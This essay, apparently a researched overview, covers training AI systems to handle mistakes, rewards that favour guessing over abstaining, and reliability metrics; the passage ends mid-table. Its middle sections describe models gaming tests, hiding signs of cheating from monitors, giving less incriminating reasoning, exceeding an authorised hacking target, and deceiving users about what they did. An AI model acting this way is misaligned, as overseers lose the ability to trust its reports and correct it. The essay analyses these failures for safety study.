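At the tea table, the second round includes places where the previous cup is wrong. The waiter's label still follows the card, so the robot now has examples where the two rules give different answers. Once it reads the cards, a mistake affects only one cup. If it still makes one mistake per thousand cups, it gets an average of 0.1 cups wrong out of 100 when it serves alone, the same rate as in the test on the waiter's tables.

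Ross and his co-authors prove that the extra cost then grows like uTε, plus a constant. Here T is the length of the task, ε is the error rate in the situations the learner gets into, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows in proportion to T. If not, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than the one for plain copying. DAgger helps by teaching the learner to recover, so it helps little where recovery is impossible.

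Engineers can add mistakes to training on purpose, so the learner doesn't have to make them itself. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) describes how Goff and colleagues trained a car on examples of flawless driving. The car drifted until it straddled the edge of its lane, so the engineers shifted the camera's position at random in a simulated version of the road and trained the car to steer back.

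### Mistakes with corrections attached

Language models also build on their own output, since each word they write becomes part of what they read next. Most published text contains few errors because writers remove them before publishing, so researchers have tried putting errors back into training text.

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on computer-generated, school-style problems with worked solutions. A typical problem is to work out how many backpacks a school has from many interrelated facts about its classrooms. The usual mistake is to start calculating a quantity before working out the numbers it depends on. The researchers inserted mistakes of this kind at random, each followed by a marker meaning "go back" and then the correct step. They compared a model trained on these solutions with one trained on flawless solutions. Both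 were trained on the same amount of text, so the model trained with mistakes was given fewer problems.

The models generally did better as the text contained more mistakes, up to about one for every two steps. Accuracy on 23-step problems rose from 78% to 94%, though no training problem had needed more than 15 steps.

The model mostly didn't copy the many mistakes it read, even though the researchers had done nothing to stop it from learning the wrong steps. Suppose two right steps and eight wrong ones are possible at some point, and half of the examples go wrong there. Each right step then appears in about 25% of the examples and each wrong one in about 6%, so a model that picks the most likely step will still be right. With mistakes inserted at a rate of 20%, the finished models went back less than once in every three problems.

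Ye and colleagues also found that detecting an error is much easier than correcting it. With slight adjustments, a model trained only on flawless solutions could detect its own errors with 99% accuracy. But having it try again whenever it detected one raised the accuracy of its solutions only from 78% to 80%. They could not add the skill of correcting errors afterwards with LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that freezes the original model and trains a small set of added numbers. Retraining the whole model worked, but took as much training as including the mistakes from the start.

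Raczkowska, Belluzzo and colleagues (2025), in *RetrySQL*, repeated the experiment on a practical task, turning English questions into database queries. They continued training an existing 1.5-billion-parameter model on reasoning steps with errors and corrections inserted. The model did up to 4 percentage points better than with error-free steps, and LoRA failed again. They call the benefit "a universal law", but that claim is too broad for evidence from only school arithmetic and database queries.

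Later that year, Wu and colleagues got a much worse result. They fine-tuned three small models on four-digit multiplication and four-by-four sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the solutions contained one to four planted errors, each followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. Compared with models trained on clean solutions, these models gained little or nothing on multiplication. On sudoku, two gained about 10 percentage points and the third gained nothing.

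The planted errors were realistic. The researchers had studied the errors that such models make, and over 95% of a sample of real errors also appeared among the planted ones. But the models learned to recognise errors mainly where the researchers had planted them. On sudoku, one model flagged 94% of planted errors but only 8% of those made by a copy trained on clean solutions. On multiplication, the same model flagged 78% of the copy's errors but corrected only 40%, and in many of the failures it repeated the same wrong step.

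Wu and colleagues conclude that a model's natural errors depend on context in a way that randomly inserted errors don't reproduce. The argument for DAgger is similar, since it holds that a learner needs practice in the situations its own actions lead to. It may also matter that Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models that were already trained, whereas Ye and colleagues included mistakes from the start of training.

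Work from autumn 2026 has not settled the question. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters to recover from their own mistakes. These models outperformed models trained only on their own correct answers, and they kept improving with more data while the others stalled. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) reports the opposite from a small pilot. A teacher that could see the solution wrote corrections to faulty reasoning, and a program checked that they were right. Student models trained on these corrections got better at predicting such corrections, but they did worse than models without that training when they had to continue from an error by themselves. The pilot tested them on only 20 to 25 questions, so its result is more a reason for caution than a refutation.

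Some models may already be able to correct their own errors but usually don't do so unprompted. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), the model Qwen3-14B scored 12% when it had to recover from errors in its own output. With the word "Wait" appended, it scored 87%, slightly more than it did in its reasoning mode.

### Learning only from wrong answers

GRPO learns nothing from eight wrong answers because it only compares them with one another. A method that scored each answer against a fixed standard would mark all eight as bad. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) tested this on school mathematics problems with groups of only four answers. In one logged run, 69% of the groups were all right or all wrong. A common variant of GRPO reached 28.4% accuracy, while scoring each answer against a fixed reference reached 73.8%. With groups of eight, the gap was much smaller, 81.7% against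 85.8%, because fewer groups were all right or all wrong.

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, went further and removed the right answers. They had a model write eight answers to each of 7,500 mathematics problems. One version of the training used only the right answers and made them more likely, while another used only the wrong answers and made them less likely. The table gives results on new problems from the same collection for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics.

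| Training | Right in a single attempt | Right at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Both, with GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% |
| Both, with right answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% |

The model trained only on its wrong answers did almost as well on a single attempt as one trained with GRPO. Its answers also stayed varied, so with enough attempts it could still solve every problem the original model could. Training only on right answers made the model repeat solutions it had already found and lose others.

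The difference comes from how training adjusts the model's scores for each possible step. Suppose the model has four possible next steps, with probabilities of 50%, 40%, 9% and 1%. It takes the first, and the answer turns out wrong. Training lowers that step's score by an amount proportional to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities, by 0.2, 0.045 and 0.005. Most of the increase therefore goes to the step the model already considered next best, and very little goes to the implausible one at 1%. If the first step had led to a right answer, training on right answers would have raised its score and lowered the others, and the second step would have dropped the most even if it was equally valid.

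This works only if the second-best option is often good. The original model could already solve 96.9% of the problems given 256 attempts, so training had to steer it towards solutions it could already find. Zhu and colleagues describe the effect as refining existing knowledge. A model with poor alternatives would move from one bad answer to another. Zhu and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen models, which are already strong at mathematics. Performance declined when they trained on wrong answers alone for hundreds of steps, but giving the right answers a small weight prevented this.

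### Planned mistakes and permitted ones

The best evidence for designing mistakes into training comes from Ye and colleagues and from the car that learned to steer back into its lane. In both cases, the builders deliberately added errors to the training data, paired each with the right response, and got a better system than they did with flawless examples. *RetrySQL* reports a similar but smaller gain. But Wu and colleagues show that it is easy to add the wrong errors, and that a model may learn to catch those and few others.

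DAgger and the experiments with wrong answers support a more modest policy, in which the builder only lets the learner make the errors it would make anyway and supplies a label or a mark. The research on difficulty falls in between, because the builder plans for a certain rate of failure but doesn't choose the particular failures.

Clean data still works better when nobody marks or corrects the errors. *Shape of Thought* (2025) trained a small model to imitate solutions, some of which contained invented formulas and false steps with no correction. Accuracy suffered little until about a quarter of the solutions were flawed, then fell steadily, by up to 0.09 when all of them were. But solutions written by another model sometimes improved the small model more than correct solutions written by people, even when the model-written ones ended in a wrong answer, apparently because their style was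 closer to what the small model would have written.

*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) reviews research that found near misses teach a model considerably more than random wrong answers do. If the tea robot has filled one cup to within a millimetre of the brim, it would learn much more from a cup that overflowed than from a pot emptied on the floor.

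## Does demanding perfection make systems guess or hide their mistakes?

A program that marks answers right or wrong usually gives "I don't know" the same mark as a mistake. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is one reason chatbots still make things up. They asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

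Suppose a test asks for the birthdays of 365 strangers. A model that picks a date at random each time will get about one right and state 364 falsehoods. A model that always admits ignorance will state no falsehoods and score zero, so it ranks lower. The same is true of better guesses. An answer with a probability p of being right earns p points on average, and "I don't know" earns nothing, so it pays to answer unless p is zero. (The KWIK learner at least received the right answer each time it abstained.)

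Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, the tests that developers use to compare models. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at best.

Initial training leaves gaps in what a model knows, so it has to guess or abstain. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by reading them. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from initial training will probably get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. The number of facts that appear once roughly indicates how many never appear. But a finished chatbot can still avoid falsehoods. OpenAI, which employs most of the researchers, points out in its summary of the paper that a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

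Training can make models abstain less often if developers use a benchmark's scores as the reward. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) gives the example of a set of school mathematics problems on which GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, gives zero to any response without the right number. If a model attempts a problem eight times and makes one lucky guess, makes four wrong guesses and says three times that it doesn't know, GRPO strongly reinforces the lucky guess and discourages the admissions exactly as much as the wrong guesses.

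### Charging for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. An answer that is right with probability p then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering, so it should answer. If it is 70% sure it can expect −0.2, so it should abstain. Some human exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have used penalties for the same purpose.

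The confidence threshold can also be calculated from the penalty. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests commercial products that look up documents before they reply, and deducts 4 points for each wrong answer, so answering improves the expected score only above 80% confidence. It doesn't give the products this scoring rule because it aims to measure how they behave as sold.

Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated because the choice of penalty can change which model ranks first. Recent results from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, are an example. Its test, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AA-Omniscience*, covers subjects such as law and health. It deducts 1 point for a wrong answer, which in effect sets t at 0.5. At the start of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at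 68%. Its net score was only 46, so it must have got about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and gave wrong answers to 11% of the questions it didn't get right, so it got about 59% of all questions right and 5% wrong.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | about 2 | about 45 |

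The last row rescores the same answers, and both models might have abstained more if they had been told of a higher penalty.

The accuracy ranking doesn't show how widely models differ in how often they give a wrong answer when they don't give the right one. Artificial Analysis defines a model's hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all the responses that weren't right. By that definition, the rate for Fable 5.1 works out to about 69%, while Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest, at 4%. In April, on an earlier version of the test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a rate of 86%. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarizes Anthropic's system card, a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety, for Claude Mythos Preview. It reports results on 100 hard questions from an internal test. The model got 60.1% right and was unsure on 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong, so it was wrong about twice as often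 as it admitted uncertainty.

Kalai and colleagues claim that only a change to the main benchmarks can solve the problem. The low rate for Argon makes that doubtful, and so does *Jais 3* (2026), a report from the developers of a family of Arabic-centred models. Two of the three leading models the developers tested guessed almost every time they didn't know the answer, but all six of the developers' own models mostly admitted that they didn't know. Developers can evidently reduce guessing while most popular benchmarks still reward it, although a public ranking that penalises errors may be part of their reason for doing so.

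Abstention also has drawbacks for users. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B both gave acceptable answers 38.8% of the time, but Gemma made things up on 58.7% of the questions and Llama on only 30%, because Llama abstained more. That is clearly better for Llama's users. But Claude Sonnet 4 and two OpenAI models declined to answer about half the questions or more, and someone who gets no answer half the time may stop asking.

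A single threshold also penalizes all errors equally, no matter how serious they are. At t = 0.75, a wrong birthday and a wrong dose of medicine both lose 3 points. Kalai and colleagues would ideally match the penalty to the likely harm, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on who is asking and why.

### Following a threshold

The remedy assumes that a model can act on the threshold it is given. Moon (2026) tested this in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* by asking twelve versions of four small open models 500 factual questions. Under the rule with t = 0.75, they abstained on 20% of the questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91%.

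With that line included, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Moon notes that abstention was already above 90%, so models that doubted nearly all their answers could have been following the rule. Without the line, however, the same change lowered abstention by 5.5 points. A model that followed the rule wouldn't abstain less as the penalty rose, unless the threshold changed how sure it was of its answers.

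Larger models respond better to the confidence threshold, t, but still answer too often. Moon reports that Kalai and colleagues later tested four leading models, which abstained more as t rose. When t was 0.75 or 0.9, all four still scored worse than a model that never answered. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) finds that models also score lower than they could if they acted on the confidence they state.

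A developer can instead apply the threshold outside the model. Moon had each model estimate the chance that its own answer was right, corrected the estimates against questions with known answers, and withheld every answer below the threshold t. The share of questions answered then fell as it should, from 46% at t = 0.5 to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. The correction is the weak point, because when Moon derived it from one set of questions and applied it to another, the method scored worse at t = 0.75 than never answering.

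### Rewarding "I don't know"

Developers can also reward abstention during training. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with full marks for a right answer or for saying it was uncertain, and none for a wrong answer. The model had rarely abstained before. Afterwards it abstained on 55.2% of one set of factual questions and 27.5% of a set of difficult science questions, while its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms.

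That reward is highest for a model that never answers. The paper attributes the better result to the model keeping its confident answers and replacing the doubtful ones, which is the easiest way to raise the reward with little change in behaviour.

Some training runs do end with the model no longer answering. *KARL* (2026) describes how this can happen when a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1. Suppose a model tries a hard question eight times, gets it wrong six times and abstains twice. GRPO then reinforces the two abstentions as strongly as it would two right answers. On questions like this, training favours abstention even if the model would have found the answer with a little more practice. If the model comes to abstain in all eight attempts, the rewards are equal and provide no training signal, so it may never start answering again.

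The size of the penalty makes no difference in such a group, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The weights are the same whether a wrong answer loses 1 point or 9. A penalty of t/(1 − t) affects the weights only in groups that also contain a right answer.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstention reduced wrong answers without badly damaging performance, especially in larger models. But a model can learn to abstain without learning when it should. Moon trained one model with thresholds for answering of 0.5 and 0.9, then tested it at others. At 0.3, where it should have answered more freely than at 0.5, it answered 17% of the questions instead of 31%. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but this rose to at least 93% when Moon added the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words."

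### When only cheating succeeds

A guess may turn out to be right, but on some tasks a model can earn the reward for success only by cheating.

Suppose a developer asks a model to write a program that passes a set of tests, and one of the tests wrongly expects 2 + 2 to equal 5. The model can pass only by cheating, for example by making the program print 5 for that test or by editing the test. If one of its eight attempts cheats, GRPO reinforces that attempt as strongly as it would a lucky guess and discourages the seven honest failures, including one that explains what is wrong with the test. Wrong answers can be useful in training only if the grading correctly identifies them as wrong.

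OpenAI built a test of this temptation after the Hugging Face incident. It took some of the hardest problems from a collection of hacking exercises, in which a model proves it has broken into a target by retrieving hidden text called a flag. It then planted a second flag in the software that ran the exercise, outside the target the model had permission to attack. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the released product's safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, never did.

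The result is encouraging but hard to interpret, since a model that detects a trap may behave well because the trap looks like a test. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks also behaved worse in other ways. This effect was smaller when the training instructions told the model that cheating this way was acceptable.

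A plausible reason that permission to cheat would improve a model's behaviour is that it changes what the model learns from the same action. Suppose the tea robot has been told to keep the room clean but spills tea on the carpet, out of the camera's view. Training then strengthens a habit of doing what scores well even when it goes against the owner's wishes, and the robot could apply that habit to the till. If the robot is told instead that only the table counts in this exercise, the same spill is consistent with its instructions, so training creates less of a bad habit that could spread.

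This tolerance is narrow. The model still receives the reward for the shortcut, so it still gets better at taking it. If a developer has found the shortcut, fixing the test is usually better than permitting it. Permitting shortcuts is more useful when the developer suspects they exist but hasn't found them.

Giving a model permission to make mistakes during training may also hide some of the damage. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can leave bad behaviour tied to particular cues in a model's instructions. A robot trained with permission to spill might behave perfectly in ordinary tests but behave badly again when a customer says something that resembles the training instructions.

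### Punishing what shows

Penalising detected cheating, like penalising wrong guesses, discourages only the attempts that are likely to fail. Suppose a model gains 1 point for an undetected cheat, loses 3 points for a detected one and gets nothing for an honest failure. It then scores better on average by cheating than by failing honestly whenever its chance of escaping notice is above 75%. This cut-off is useful for guesses because the remaining answers are the ones most likely to be right, but the remaining cheats are the ones most likely to go unnoticed. Researchers have found that penalising a model for visible signs of cheating can teach it to hide the signs and keep cheating.

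Some researchers therefore try to reward a model for reporting its own faults. OpenAI tested this idea in late 2025 and called the reports confessions. The difficulty is making sure that admitting a fault doesn't lower the model's score. If the robot lost its marks for the dry table by admitting to the wet carpet, it would score higher by keeping quiet. Scoring the report separately, and only for accuracy, lets the robot admit the spill without losing those marks.

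But then the robot also keeps its reward for the spill, so training continues to encourage spilling. The report helps only if somebody acts on it, for example by pointing a second camera at the carpet. In the case of OpenAI's impossible spreadsheet task, if the first agent that looked for a way around the block had reported truthfully, staff could have found the faulty task weeks before agents reached the internet.

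If whoever checks the robot's reports can't see the carpet, they may mark a true report of a spill as false and a denial as true, which would teach the robot to deny the faults that nobody else can find. Marking reports only as right or wrong also causes problems when spills are rare. If 95% of pours are clean, a robot that always reports "no spill" is right 95% of the time without checking. The designer can penalize a missed spill more than a false alarm, but if the difference is too large, the robot will report a spill every time.

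### The hospital that seemed to have it backwards

Hospitals have a similar problem, because they learn about many errors only if staff report them. The organisational researcher Amy Edmondson tested whether better-run hospital units made fewer drug errors. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of her 1996 paper, reports that across eight units, detected error rates were higher where staff thought more highly of their nurse manager and their unit.

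In Behavioral Scientist's *The Intelligent Failure that Led to the Discovery of Psychological Safety*, Edmondson recalls being puzzled, since good teamwork ought to prevent errors. Then it occurred to her that the good teams might report more of them. Suppose one unit makes 10 errors and reports eight, while another makes 20 and reports five. The first unit's record looks worse, although it makes half as many errors. Eight units is a small sample, and a correlation can't show that openness caused the difference. But her explanation fits the result better than the idea that good leadership causes mistakes.

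Developers who count a model's detected faults have the same trouble. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also found Astra less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. OpenAI's monitors read that reasoning along with the model's actions. Astra may well behave better, as the test with the planted flag suggests, but some of the drop could come from misbehaviour that has become harder to detect.

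The comparison with nurses fails because nurses and models report mistakes for different reasons. A nurse who gives the wrong drug usually wanted the patient to recover, but fear of blame keeps her quiet. If her manager removes that fear, her concern for the patient gives her a reason to report the mistake. A model trained by reward may have no such concern. Its willingness to report depends on which behaviors its training reinforced, so a developer who only stops punishing errors may get no more reports than before.

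Nurses' errors are also mostly slips, and a hospital that forgives a slip doesn't reward the nurse for making it. Reward hacking is closer to falsifying a drug chart to meet a target, which few hospital managers would forgive, and reinforcement learning rewards it every time it succeeds.

### The model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, less than a month after the release of GPT-6 Astra, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the planned release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor and exceeded its authority more often. It didn't always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

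An agent's mistakes and its false reports about them make each other harder to deal with. If an agent deletes the wrong files and says so, the user may be able to restore them from a backup. If it says it only tidied the folder, the user may not find out until the backup is gone.

OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model, but the next version did worse on the same qualities, which shows that honesty doesn't always improve from one model to the next. OpenAI has not published an explanation, so the case doesn't show that pressure to succeed caused the change. Rewarding a model for finishing tasks would encourage it to go ahead without permission and overstate what it has done, but other changes in training could have had the same effect.

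Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the decision was a normal part of business because the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further with reinforcement learning and use it for later versions of GPT-6. If that training rewards the model for passing the tests that GPT-6.1 failed, passing them will be weaker evidence of honesty, because the model may only have learned what the tests can detect.

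## How reliable must a system be before it is used?

OpenAI judged GPT-6.1 Astra unfit for release, but the models it does release also make mistakes. Every developer has to decide how many mistakes are too many, and a low error rate on single steps can still mean that most long jobs fail. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time, and one wrong step spoils the job, it completes only about 37% of 100-step jobs (0.99^100). To complete 99% of them, it would need to get about 99.99% of steps right.

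That calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. Suppose a checker catches and repairs 90% of the wrong steps. Then only one step in 1,000 stays wrong, and the system completes about 90% of its jobs. But checkers also make mistakes, and if this one spoils one correct step in every 200, the completion rate drops to 55%.

Errors may also cluster. A system that gets 99% of steps right can complete 99% of its jobs if all its errors fall in one job out of every hundred.

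### Once in five tries, or five times out of five

An agent with an independent 70% chance of success on each attempt has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries and a 17% chance of succeeding in all five. Researchers call these measures pass@5 and pass^5. Pass@5 matters to a programmer who can test five drafts and keep one that works, while pass^5 matters to an airline whose agent gets the same refund request from five customers. If the agent instead always succeeds on 70% of tasks and always fails on the rest, both measures are 70%.

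Real agents fall somewhere in between. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, for example, GPT-5 attempted tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general tasks, such as finding facts on the web, and 26 customer service tasks. They ran each task five times, and also reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed the format of the data. One of their twelve measures, consistency of outcome, gives a model a score of (2p − 1)² on each task, where p is the share of its attempts that succeed. The score is 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds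 four times in five, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Because a model that fails every task gets a perfect score, the measure means little without the success rate.

Over those two years, reliability improved much less than accuracy did. Recent models were better at estimating their chances of success and broke fewer rules, but they were barely more consistent, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled broken tools well, but some did worse when the same request was reworded. The tests covered only two sets of tasks, and a language model judged which actions broke the rules, so the individual scores are less trustworthy than the general pattern.

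### An hour at 50%, a quarter of an hour at 80%

METR measures an AI agent's ability by the length of the tasks it can do. It times human experts on tasks that mostly involve software, runs the agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the agent's success rate. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts 50% success, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original study, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon was 15 minutes. Kwa, West and colleagues found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that models' 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

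Since May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR has described measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. It also warns that the human times behind these figures probably overstate how long the tasks would take somebody who already knows the project. The tasks are also tidier than most paid work, with clear instructions and results that a program can score, and agents do worse on messier tasks.

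METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, the figure many buyers would want. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and faulty tasks would distort the result. If an agent may fail only one task in 100, a single wrong answer key can account for that one failure.

### Does an agent have a half-life?

One way to estimate a 99% horizon is to assume a shape for the curve. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest one, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance. For a task of length t and a 50% horizon h,

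success rate = (1/2)^(t/h)

In this model, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The model would make sense if a long task were a series of small ones, if failing any of them could end the attempt, and if agents seldom recovered from their mistakes. Requiring an extra "nine" of reliability, such as 99.9% instead of 99%, makes the horizon (the length of task an agent can complete at that reliability) about ten times shorter. If horizons doubled every seven months, the pace METR first measured, agents would need about two years to make up for that.

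Ord noticed at the time that people's success rates fell more slowly on long tasks than the model predicts. In February 2026, he withdrew the hypothesis for AI agents as well, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Later analyses had replaced t/h in the formula's exponent with (t/h)^κ. The failure rate is constant if κ is 1 and declines as the task goes on if κ is below 1. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that the fits gave κ values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading AI models.

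The table applies both versions to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon, with κ = 0.7 for the declining rate.

| Required success rate | Horizon if the failure rate is constant | Horizon if it declines (κ = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59 minutes | 59 minutes |
| 80% | 19 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 99% | 51 seconds | 8 seconds |

A failure rate that declines during a task makes long tasks more likely to succeed, raising the predicted success rate on a four-hour task from 6% to 16%. But it also makes high reliability harder to achieve, because more of the failures come early.

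Zhao argues that such curves can't show whether the failure rate declines within a task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 1% chance of failure per minute, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The average chance of failure in the first minute is 5.5%. After an hour, nearly all the attempts still running are on easy tasks, so the average has fallen to about 1%, even though the chance of failure per minute stayed the same within each task.

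Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether a system's failure rate stays constant as tasks get longer. If it does, the system should succeed in both of two runs of a 30-minute task as often as in one run of a 60-minute task of the same kind, because the two short runs together give it as many chances to fail as the long one. If it succeeds in both short runs more often than in the long one, failures are growing faster than task length. Zhao found this pattern for the five strongest models in METR's original data. In the larger task suite that METR (2026) introduced in January, the result depended on how the human completion times were obtained. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten strongest models clearly showed the pattern.

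Even where the pattern holds, it may be because early errors make later ones more likely, or because a task that takes a person twice as long is more than twice as hard for an agent. Zhao's analysis also depends on assumptions that METR's data can't confirm. The half-life model has lost its author's support, but the evidence for a declining failure rate is weak too. Nobody can yet say with confidence how long a task an agent can complete with 99% reliability.

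Zhao also cites an estimate by Merlet Echavarría that relies on less theory. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task in a single attempt, it has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in four attempts at a task that takes only about 25 minutes.

### One in a billion

Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks may be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its work. If it acts alone and fails unpredictably on the other 10%, it may be unacceptable. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most AI agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic, so a single failure rate leaves out the most important information, which is how severe the failures are.

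Aircraft engineers deal with this by setting a separate limit for each degree of severity. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the American aviation regulator, gives these limits for each way in which an airliner's systems can fail:

| Severity | Typical effect on people | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
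| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains how to derive the last figure. If systems should cause no more than one fatal accident in 10 million hours, and a large aircraft has about 100 kinds of failure that could cause one, each kind may occur at most once in a billion hours.

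A billion hours is about 114,000 years, which is too long to test, so engineers calculate a system's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, and either can keep the aircraft flying, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if 1% of failures have a cause that disables both, such as a fire in a shared duct, the aircraft will lose both about once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times as often as a limit of once in a billion hours allows. The same problem arises when a developer uses a second copy of a language model to check the first, because both copies were trained on the same data and may miss the same errors.

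The FAA therefore uses calculated failure rates to supplement engineering judgement, not to replace it. Designers must assume that any single part will fail during a flight, however unlikely, and show that the failure wouldn't be catastrophic. Multiple failures count as a single failure unless the designers can show that they are independent.

### Failures to spend

Companies that run internet services usually set much looser limits, and some consider it a mistake to aim for perfection. In Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives*, a speaker credits Ben Treynor Sloss, who founded Google's reliability engineering group, with realising that 100% is the wrong target for nearly everything.

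Google's *Embracing Risk* gives reasons not to make a service as reliable as possible. A small improvement in reliability can cost 100 times as much as the previous one, and it takes engineers away from work on new features. Users may not notice the improvement, because somebody whose phone works 99% of the time can't tell whether a website works 99.99% or 99.999% of the time. For a service that earns $1 million, raising the success rate from 99.9% to 99.99% brings in at most another $900, so it isn't worth doing if it costs more than that.

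Google's product managers therefore choose a target, and the gap between the target and 100% is the error budget for the quarter. A service that handles 2.5 million requests a day with a target of 99.99% may fail 250 of them, or 22,500 over 90 days. Developers can release new versions while some of the budget remains. A faulty release that causes 4,500 failures uses a fifth of it. When the budget is gone, releases stop while engineers make the service more robust, so developers have their own reason to test carefully.

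An error budget allows a service to fail, but does not imply that it should. Google accepts failures because it wants to release new versions of the service.

The budget also counts all failures equally, though some do more harm than others. Google compares a contacts app that sometimes fails to load profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to a stranger. Google's engineers would fix the pictures while the service kept running, but they might shut it down completely to stop the leak. Unlike a missing picture, which a user can fix by reloading the page, a leak cannot be undone. For the same reason, a hospital could hardly accept a set number of overdoses each quarter from a dosing system.

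### A letter and a dose

A simple calculation can combine error rates, harm and the cost of checking. Let B be the benefit of using a system once, e its error rate and H the average harm from an error. A check by a person costs C and catches a share d of the errors. The net value of each use is

without a check: B − eH

with a check: B − C − e(1 − d)H

The table compares a program that drafts routine letters with one that recommends drug doses. The amounts are invented, and the harm from a wrong dose is an average over many harmless errors and a few fatal ones.

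| | Drafting assistant | Drug-dosing system |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit per use | £5 | £5 |
| Error rate | 1 in 20 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Average harm per error | £20 | £100,000 |
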